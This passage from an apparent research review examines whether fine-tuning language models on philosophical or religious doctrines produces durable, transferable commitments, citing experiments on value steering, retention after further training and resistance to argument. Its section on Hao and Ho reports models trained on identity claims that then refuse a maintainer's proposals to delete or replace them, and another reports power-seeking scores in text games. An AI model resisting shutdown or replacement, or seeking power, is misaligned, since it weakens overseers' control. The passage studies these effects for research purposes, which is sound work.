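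Even these figures overstate the shift, because Nie and colleagues add the fall in the probability of the old verdict to the rise in the probability of the new one. The probabilities of the verdicts add up to 1, so this counts most of the change twice. A figure of 34 can therefore reflect a shift of about 17 percentage points.

How far a model's ratings fell did not predict how far its judgements moved. Qwen's ratings for justice and equality fell by only 1.2 points and its ratings for personal security by 1.3, yet these values had the largest effects on its verdicts. Its ratings for tolerance fell by 2.8 points, but its verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction. Falcon's ratings for personal security fell by 2.2 points, and its verdicts also moved in the wrong direction.

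Nie and colleagues attribute the failure on politeness to a mismatch between their training statements, which were about saying "please" and smiling at strangers, and the posts with that label, which were about difficult relationships and personal boundaries. Dependability transferred better because the statements about keeping promises to friends closely matched the disputes. A philosophical school's doctrine may also transfer only to situations that resemble the ones in its training text.

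They also set several values at once and tested the models on 134 text adventure games in which a player can lie, steal or seize power. The scores count a player's harmful acts relative to a random player, who scores 100. One profile gave the lowest rating to dominance and wealth and a high one to justice. With it, Qwen's power-seeking fell from 128 to 102 and the harm it did to others from 194 to 102, while it played the games about as well as before. Another profile gave the highest rating to caring and justice but did not lower the rating for wealth, and both of Qwen's scores barely changed. For Qwen, lowering the ratings for power seems to have mattered more than raising those for concern for others. Falcon hardly changed under any profile, and Llama committed more moral violations under all four, including the one designed to prevent them.

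### Teaching a model what "I" means

A cleaner test of implied commitments is to train a model on one philosophical claim without teaching it how to act on that claim. Hao and Ho (2026) did this with claims about personal identity in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They trained five open models, including gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 1,200 questions and answers about what the word "I" refers to when the model uses it. In one version, the model is its file of weights, and it ends when no copy of that file exists. In the others, it is the running process, the whole family of related models, its goal or its preferences. They removed any text that expressed a wish, an intention, a value judgement or a claim about consciousness, and used another model to check the remaining text.

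They then described a maintainer who proposes to end one of these five things and keep the others, and asked the model whether it approved. They also asked which of the five it would carry over to a new deployment first. The table shows the changes from the untuned models, in percentage points, for the thing each version had learned to call "I".

| The model learned that it is | Refuses to end it | Ranks it first to keep |
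|---|---|---|
| Its weights | +45 | +74 |
| The running process | +52 | +45 |
| Its model family | +27 | +55 |
| Its goal | +8 | +46 |
| Its preferences | +24 | +4 |

Refusals fell in 14 of 20 comparisons when the proposal was to end one of the other four things, so the models did not become more protective in general. The five versions therefore serve as controls for one another.

The models also applied the claim to a new case. Hao and Ho proposed shutting down a deployment, deleting its parameters and giving its work to a replacement. The version that identified with its weights approved 74 per cent of the time when the replacement was an identical copy, and 18 per cent when it was an unrelated model. The untuned models approved 47 and 58 per cent of the time. If training had only taught the model to object to deletion, its approval would not have depended on the replacement.

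But the claim does not entail the preference, since a person can believe that they end when their body dies and not mind, as Epicurus recommended. The training text specified when the model would end but did not describe ending as bad. The models must have added that premise themselves, probably because most people whose writing they learned from want to go on existing. So a model may draw conclusions from a doctrine by combining it with ordinary assumptions that the school rejected. For example, a model that had learned the Stoic doctrine that poverty is not an evil might conclude that there is no reason to help the poor. Critics of the Stoics have argued that this follows, but the Stoics denied it.

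The experiment asked models to choose between labelled options in described situations, and the choices had no real consequences for them. Some of the tests also closely resembled the training text. For example, a model trained to identify with its weights recognised an identical copy as itself 70 per cent of the time, which mostly shows that it learned what it was trained on.

### Beliefs that come with a claim to be conscious

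Making a model assert that it is conscious can also change its other answers. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, steered three small chatbots to do this without training them. They took the difference between a model's activations on replies that affirm its consciousness and on replies that deny it, and added that difference to the model's activations. They then asked the model to rate from 0 to 10 how far various things have minds, and compared its answers with those of 500 Americans.

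| Rated for having a mind | Untouched model | Steered model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 7.04 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Natural things other than animals | 2.26 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.11 | – |

The steered models also switched from denying life after death to affirming it, and their rating for belief in God rose from 4.58 to 5.01 on a scale from 1 to 6. Kim and colleagues emphasise that the models' answers on religion, values and happiness came closer to those of people in a large American survey.

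The steered model rated nearly everything about 7, including technology, so it had largely stopped distinguishing between things with minds and things without them. A person who came to think that a chatbot is conscious would not usually conclude that other kinds of machines are too. The added difference may represent a general readiness to attribute minds, and the claim about the model may be one instance of it. If so, the other beliefs did not follow from that claim. Steering with an unrelated claim that also requires a "yes" would show how much of the change is just a tendency to agree.

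Training on one subject can cause a similar loss of restraint. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on right-wing economics answers, which shifted its views on other subjects. They also scored its replies to leading questions for extremism, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right-wing model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions that invited far-right views, and from 0.11 to 0.31 on questions that invited far-left ones. The right-wing content of the training answers cannot explain the second rise. Giving the untuned model five of the training answers in its prompt moved its views in the same direction as fine-tuning, but less far, which fits the conditioning view of fine-tuning.

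### A creed and the same rules without it

A school can also teach rules of conduct as part of a faith. *Beyond Creed* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether this makes the rules work better. A language model wrote replies to the same 130 requests under four sets of instructions, and three small chatbots were trained on the replies. The first set listed 12 safety rules, such as not helping to make weapons. The second presented the same rules as the commandments of an invented religion whose followers carry a "Borrowed Spark", so that making weapons, for example, would "return flame to darkness". The third used the same creed but replaced 20 ordinary requests with questions that led the model to describe its nature and confess its temptations. The fourth kept the commitments and dropped the religion.

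Zhang then tested the chatbots on 320 harmful requests. The untuned models refused 56.0 per cent on average. Refusals rose to 59.4 per cent with the plain rules, 62.7 with the creed, 60.4 with the creed and confessions, and 75.1 without the religion. All three models refused most often when trained without the religion. In a smaller check on Llama, two runs with different seeds gave similar results.

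Zhang calls the fourth version "non-identity", but its rules begin with "I will not" and its instructions describe the commitments as defining how the assistant responds. In one training example, a user tells the assistant to play a character with no restrictions, and it replies that its principles "aren't a persona I can shed", which is an identity claim. The comparison is therefore better evidence against religious language than against teaching a model who it is. The fourth version also gave a practical reason for almost every rule, while the plain list gave almost none. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' finding that explaining a value works better than only demonstrating it. The fourth version's training replies were also shorter and more direct, which may have been enough to teach firmer refusals.

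Zhang argues that the fourth version did not simply refuse too much, because its scores on two multiple-choice knowledge tests held up. Those tests rarely give a model a reason to refuse, so a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous would have been a better check. Zhang also did not ask the tuned models what they are or whether the Borrowed Spark exists. The creed could have changed their stated beliefs a great deal without making them refuse more often.

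### Teaching one Stoic doctrine in four ways

A researcher could use any of these methods to teach a model the Stoic view that losing money does no harm. To train on verdicts, the researcher could reward the model for judging an honest bankrupt person better off than a rich fraudster. Many people who are not Stoics would agree with that verdict, so the model might learn only that honesty matters. The training would also need cases where Stoics and non-Stoics disagree, such as whether a thief harms an honest man by taking his savings.

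A single rating cannot express the Stoic view that money is a "preferred indifferent", which is worth choosing but not necessary for a good life. Training a model to give the statement "Having money matters to me" a 1, the lowest level of agreement, would fit the Cynics better than the Stoics, because the Cynics despised wealth.

Training on a creed would teach the model to say that it follows Zeno, and would probably make it sound more Stoic. But Zhang's results give little reason to expect that a creed would guide the model's other answers better than the same doctrine in plain language.

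Hao and Ho's method fits the Stoic doctrine best. The researcher would train one copy of the model on statements about what harm is, with all advice, examples about money and mentions of the Stoics removed. A second copy would learn Aristotle's view that a good life also needs some good fortune, and a third the Epicurean view that only pain is bad. A user would then ask all three whether a friend who was cheated out of an inheritance, but hardly noticed, is worse off. The Aristotelian copy should say yes, and the other two should say no for different reasons. The researcher would need a second question to separate those two, such as whether a painful illness makes an honest woman's life worse.

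## How long the change lasts

A fine-tuned model rarely stays as the experimenter left it. A company may train it further on conversations or code, and users will argue with it, tell it to answer differently, or write to it in another language. A model that had internalised Stoicism would still judge the loss of someone's savings by Stoic standards under all these conditions. An experimenter can test this by training the model further, pressing it to change its answers within a conversation, and varying the language and format of the questions.

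The projects that tuned models on the writings of a philosopher or a religion don't report testing any of these. Leyva came closest when he trained his Scholastic adapter a second time, but he rewarded it for its own replies, so the training had nothing to change. De Bernardis trained for longer, but only on more of the same text, and he tested the model with the same archaic prompts.

*Six Llamas* put its prompts to each model at ten temperature settings, but stable answers across temperatures are not evidence that the change lasts, because temperature changes neither the weights nor the prompt. When a model chooses between two one-word answers, a temperature of T divides the log-odds between them by T. An answer with a probability of 70 per cent at temperature 1 therefore has about 84 per cent at 0.5 and 60 per cent at 2, and remains the preferred answer at every setting. The relation is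 looser for long answers, but the test still shows only how strongly the model favours an answer before its weights or prompt change.

### A measure of retention

To measure how much of a change survives, an experimenter needs three scores on the same test: the untuned model's (S₀), the tuned model's (S₁), and the tuned model's after later training (S₂). Retention is the part of the original gain that is left:

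R = (S₂ − S₀) / (S₁ − S₀).

In an invented example, an untuned model denies that lost savings are a harm in 20 answers out of 100. Training on the Stoics raises this to 60, and further training on 5,000 ordinary conversations lowers it to 30. Retention, the share of the increase that remains, is (30 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 25 per cent.

The later training might also have changed the score of a model that was never tuned on the Stoic texts. If the untuned model gives the Stoic answer 26 times after the same 5,000 conversations, only four of the remaining ten points come from the Stoic texts, and retention falls to 10 per cent. Retention also means little when the original gain was small. If tuning had raised the score only from 20 to 24, a later score of 22 would give 50 per cent retention, but chance alone moves such a score by about four points.

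### Ordinary training after lessons in compassion

The most useful data come from *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), in which Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained two copies of the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one on about 2,500 machine-written memos, abstracts and news articles about invented studies, which found that attention to animal welfare led to better results. They trained the other on a similar number of questions and answers that expressed concern for animals. A judge model then scored each copy's advice on 26 practical questions, such as how a city should move a colony of foxes out of a park.

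| Score (per cent) | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before ordinary training | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| After 2,500 ordinary examples | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| After 5,000 ordinary examples | 52.2 | 51.7 |

The ordinary examples were instructions and answers unrelated to animals. Training on the first 2,500 removed most of the documents' lead, and the next 2,500 removed the rest, although the documents had contained 5.12 million tokens about compassion, compared with 0.19 million in the answers.

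Both copies had learned from text about animals, so this result doesn't mean that the model lost everything the documents had taught it. In a separate experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh made a better comparison by training a control model on documents about urban density. After 5,000 ordinary examples, the control scored 44.8 per cent and a model trained on the animal documents scored 55.7 per cent, so a gap of about 11 points remained.

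The retention figure depends heavily on the baseline. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report an untuned score of 10.2 per cent for the base version of Llama. With that as S₀, retention after 5,000 examples is 42.0/66.6, or 63 per cent. But ordinary training alone raised the base model's score to between 17 and 20 per cent, apparently by teaching it to answer questions, which the chatbot version had already learned to do. With the urban-density control's score of 44.8 as the baseline, retention is 7.4/32.0, or 23 per cent. The lower figure is more accurate, though an exact one would also need the control's score before ordinary training.

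### The subject of the later training

Seawell and colleagues tested whether the subject of later training matters. They started from a base Llama 3.1 8B model that had already learned compassion for animals from 3,000 synthetic documents. They trained one copy on 5,000 general instructions and answers from the Dolly dataset, and another on 5,000 programming problems. They also trained two copies by reinforcement learning, with 1,500 prompts each. The English scores come from 30 questions.

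| Later training | English questions (per cent) | Questions in other languages (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 38.6 |
| General helpfulness, 5,000 examples | 35.7 | 22.9 |
| Programming, 5,000 examples | 65.2 | 48.6 |
| Helpfulness, reinforcement learning | 15.4 | – |
| Programming, reinforcement learning | 30.3 | – |

The model's score on the English questions fell 25 points after training on the helpfulness examples. After training on the programming examples it rose to 65.2, a change small enough to be due to chance. The replies differed too. When a farmer asked about culling wild horses, the model trained on helpfulness gave advice on permits and the cost per head. The model trained on programming also suggested culling, but discussed how to do it humanely and offered fertility control and relocation as alternatives.

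Seawell and colleagues suggest, but did not measure, that helpfulness training interferes because it uses the same parts of the model as moral advice does, while programming uses others. Part of the fall may also come from a general loss of ability. On questions that check that a model doesn't extend moral concern to things that cannot feel, the score fell from 56 to 22 per cent after helpfulness training, and about a tenth of that model's sampled answers were partly gibberish. Training a third copy on mathematics or random web pages would have shown whether helpfulness training lowers scores unusually much or programming unusually little.

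The reinforcement-learning results conflict with those of Brazilek and Tidmarsh, who found that reinforcement learning left compassion scores almost intact while ordinary fine-tuning lowered them sharply. Both teams used a reward model from the same open-source project, so differences in the training details probably explain the conflict. Each result comes from one small model and one set of lessons.

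If doctrine fades the way compassion does, a Stoic-tuned model would lose more of its Stoic positions from later training on everyday advice than on code. A user who asks how to cope after a burglary usually gets sympathy and practical steps, and these examples teach the model to treat the loss as a harm, which Stoics deny it is.

### Later examples that omit or contradict the lesson

Later training can also weaken rules that it never mentions. Baines and colleagues, who taught models a charter for assigning ships' crews, also invented a programming language called Python 4 with eight unusual rules, such as ending each line with a double semicolon. They trained models on documents describing all eight rules, then on up to 1,024 examples, most of them programs that demonstrated four of the rules. As this second stage of training went on, models of every size followed those four rules more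 often and the other four less often, which surprised the researchers. A model may treat a rule's absence from every worked example as a sign that the rule doesn't apply. By analogy, a Stoic model trained further only on conversations about worry might lose its views on torture.

A few contrary examples overturned the charter, and a few examples favouring the charter also weakened the preference for profit. When 2 per cent of the profit-trained model's examples favoured the charter, its rate of choosing profit fell from 92 to 46 per cent. Models that had seen no examples contrary to the charter followed it however much more its crew cost, but models that had seen them followed it less as the price difference grew. Training on up to a billion tokens of documents did not prevent contrary examples from weakening the preference for the charter.

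Some changes have lasted longer. Baines and colleagues cite Kutasov and colleagues' finding that training on Claude's constitution can still improve behaviour after later reinforcement learning. Seawell and colleagues cite work by Tice and colleagues, who added documents about well-behaved AIs to a model's pre-training. This cut its rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 per cent, though later training weakened the effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh think the order may matter, because Tice and colleagues did this training before the model became a chatbot, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh did theirs afterwards.

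### Why models drift back

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers a general explanation, which it calls elasticity. The paper treats training as data compression, in which a model with limited capacity keeps the patterns that help it predict the most text. Pre-training uses trillions of tokens, while the *Meditations* is one short book, so the model retains the patterns from pre-training much more strongly.

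The paper tested this with snapshots of models at successive stages of training, and found that going back a stage was easier than going forward. For every model and dataset, training a later snapshot on the earlier stage's data gave a lower error than training the earlier snapshot on the later stage's data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports another result from the same work, that models with more training on good behaviour did better at first but got worse faster when later trained on bad behaviour. It adds that the later examples that do the most damage are those whose answers differ most from what the model would have said.

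These experiments tested safe and unsafe behaviour rather than philosophical doctrine. Elasticity also doesn't explain why programming examples didn't remove compassion for animals, unless drift depends on the later text's subject as well as its amount. In philosophy, the untuned model's default would be the ordinary view that poverty is a misfortune, which is implicit in most of its pre-training text.

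A small adapter trained on one corpus leaves the original weights in place, so later training only has to cancel what the adapter adds. The constant shift towards the training topic that Minder and colleagues found often makes predictions on ordinary text worse, so ordinary training would tend to remove it. If a Stoic adapter's new answers depend on such a shift, a few thousand ordinary examples might be enough to undo them.

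Mixing ordinary text into the original corpus should help the change last, because the model learns from the start not to bring up the topic everywhere, and later training has less to correct. But mixing can also weaken the original lesson, as Minder and colleagues found. It also doesn't prevent contrary examples from reversing the change. Baines and colleagues mixed their documents with an equal amount of ordinary text and trained all the weights instead of an adapter, and contrary examples still overrode the charter. The half-and-half mixture in the Trump-style experiment weakened the original shift, but the researcher did not train that model further. An experimenter could test whether mixing makes the change last longer by training one adapter on the Stoics alone and another on the Stoics mixed with ordinary text, giving both the same later training, and comparing how much of the change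 each retains.

### Preference training and moral reasoning

Chatbots usually learn first from example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then from preferences between answers. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that a model's stances settle mainly during supervised fine-tuning. Preference training with widely used datasets then hardly changes them, because the chosen and rejected answers in each pair express similar values. When the researchers built pairs whose values differed sharply, preference training could override what the model had learned before. Shi and Haupt's pairs of opposite positions had a similarly strong effect. A Stoic model should therefore keep its positions better through ordinary preference training than through another round of supervised fine-tuning.

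Preference training may still change how a model reasons about moral questions. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups of people. A judge model sorted the reasons in each answer into eight consequentialist types, such as saving the most lives, and eight deontological types, such as treating everyone equally. The score is the consequentialist share of the reasons minus the deontological share, so it runs from −1 to +1.

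They compared published versions of four models from just before and just after preference training with DPO.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Instella 3B | 0.26 | 0.33 |

The three larger models became more deontological and the smallest became more consequentialist, but the changes were modest. A score of 0.26 means that 63 per cent of the reasons were consequentialist, and 0.15 means about 57 per cent were.

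All four models saved the larger group more often after preference training, even the three whose reasons had become less consequentialist. Tülu's score rose from 0.80 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group. One explanation is that equal concern for everyone counts as a deontological reason, and Samway and colleagues found that models that gave this reason more often also tended to save more people. Preference training may therefore have changed the models' justifications for saving the larger group more than it changed their moral theory.

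Training models to reason at length before answering seems to have the opposite effect on the reasons they give. Samway and colleagues compared six reasoning models with similar ordinary ones, and five of the six gave more consequentialist reasons. Later training might therefore make a model tuned on Kant give more or fewer Kantian reasons, depending on the kind of training, even if that training doesn't involve ethics.

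### Contrary instructions

A model that resists a user's instructions may seem to have convictions when it has only lost the ability to follow them. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. Each question had two reasonable answers that reflected opposing values. For each of six pairs of values, such as individualism and collectivism, they trained one copy of a model to choose one side and another copy to choose the other. They trained each copy on about 220 to 250 questions, repeated three times, with the answers in both orders.

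The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 in this way and tested them on questions left out of training, including all those about work and family. By the end of training, Llama chose the trained side on practically every question when it had no instructions. The researchers also told it to answer according to one value or the other, even if this went against what it would otherwise recommend. Before training, it followed both instructions correctly on 88 per cent of questions. After 48 training steps it did so on 27 per cent, and at the end on 0.9 per cent.

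Llama had mostly lost the ability to tell the two sides apart. When Dierking and colleagues asked it which answer expressed a given value, without asking it to choose that answer, its success rate fell from 76 to 11 per cent. They then briefly trained the final models on such questions. The models' ability to identify the answer and their ability to choose it when instructed both recovered to over 90 per cent, while the models largely kept their trained preference. The questions were worded much like the instructions, so some of the recovery may come from practice at a similar task.

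Llama remained much more flexible in free text, where it could still argue for a view that it no longer chose from a list. A judge rated its written answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested value. When told to argue for the untrained side, Llama scored 6.28 before training and 5.12 after.

A committed Stoic knows what an Epicurean would say, as Seneca did. If a Stoic-tuned model always picks the Stoic option, even when told to answer as an Epicurean, that is therefore only crude evidence that it holds the position firmly. An experimenter should also ask the model to identify the Epicurean answer. The evidence of a held position is much better if the model can identify that answer, argue for it on request, and return to the Stoic answer when the request ends.

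### Counter-arguments

Most evidence on whether arguments can change a model's views comes from models that nobody had tuned to hold a particular position. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) found that models reversed their answers to political questions when the prompt contained arguments against their original stance. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested whether misleading arguments could make nine models abandon correct answers. After three rounds of these arguments on difficult knowledge questions, GPT-4o, the best of the nine, kept its correct answer in 27 per cent of cases. The first round usually changed the most answers, and weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B were easier to persuade.

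GPT-4o is an old model, and the newer ones that Sokol and colleagues tested kept their answers under pressure. Most of the philosophical and religious experiments, however, used models about the size of Llama 3.1 8B. If such a model gives up correct facts under pressure, it may also give up a Stoic doctrine mainly because it yields easily, rather than because it learned the doctrine poorly.

Slocum and colleagues planted facts in models through training, and the models often defended those facts in debate. This is the strongest evidence that training can make a position resist argument. Values seem to hold up less well. Cho and colleagues, cited by Baines and colleagues, trained models on documents about a constitution and found weaker effects when the models had to resist active pressure.

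To test how firmly a tuned model holds a school's doctrines, the experimenter should argue in both directions. For Stoicism, one set of conversations would press the tuned model to admit that losing money is a harm, and another would press the untuned model to deny it. If three rounds of argument change the untuned model's answer about as often as the tuned model's, the tuning has changed the opening answer but has not made the model hold it more firmly. The arguments should also vary in quality, since a believer may reasonably give way to a good one.

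### Other languages and formats

Seawell and colleagues used English documents to teach a model compassion, then tested it in English and in other languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hebrew and Hindi. The model scored 60.2 per cent in English and 38.6 per cent in the other languages. Without the untuned model's score on the same questions, we can't tell how much of the training's effect carried over to those languages. The loss from helpfulness training did carry over: doing that training in English lowered the scores in other languages by about 16 points.

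They also argue that values learned from documents transfer between languages better than general moral reasoning does, but the evidence for this is weak. On a separate test of moral reasoning, the model trained on programming beat the one trained on helpfulness by 25.5 points in English, but the two were level across English, Malay and Hindi combined. In that three-language run, the lead on the same 67 English questions was only 2.8 points. The large lead did not recur even in English, so its absence from the combined results is little evidence about the effect of language. The language of the replies also affects the comparison, because the programming-trained model answered Hindi questions in Hindi 60 per cent of the time and the other model 23 per cent, and both scored lower when answering in Hindi.

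A position learned in one format can carry over to another. Dierking and colleagues trained their models only on multiple-choice questions, but Llama's free-text answers moved from neutral to 6.09 on the seven-point scale, about 70 per cent of the way to full agreement with the trained side.

Choices are a harder test of whether the change lasts. Baines and colleagues trained a version of Gemma 4 on the charter documents and then on examples consistent with both the charter and the profit motive. When the model learned from example answers, it followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control model. When it learned by reinforcement without writing out its reasoning, the difference was 8 points. Models that did write out their reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheaper crew.

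Averaged over all the models that Samway and colleagues tested, the reasoning score was 0.05 when a model gave its reasons before its decision and 0.23 when it gave them afterwards. That difference is larger than any of the four changes they found after preference training. An experimenter who asked a Kant-tuned model for its reasons first in one round of tests and its decision first in the next could mistake the effect of the new order for a loss of Kantian views.
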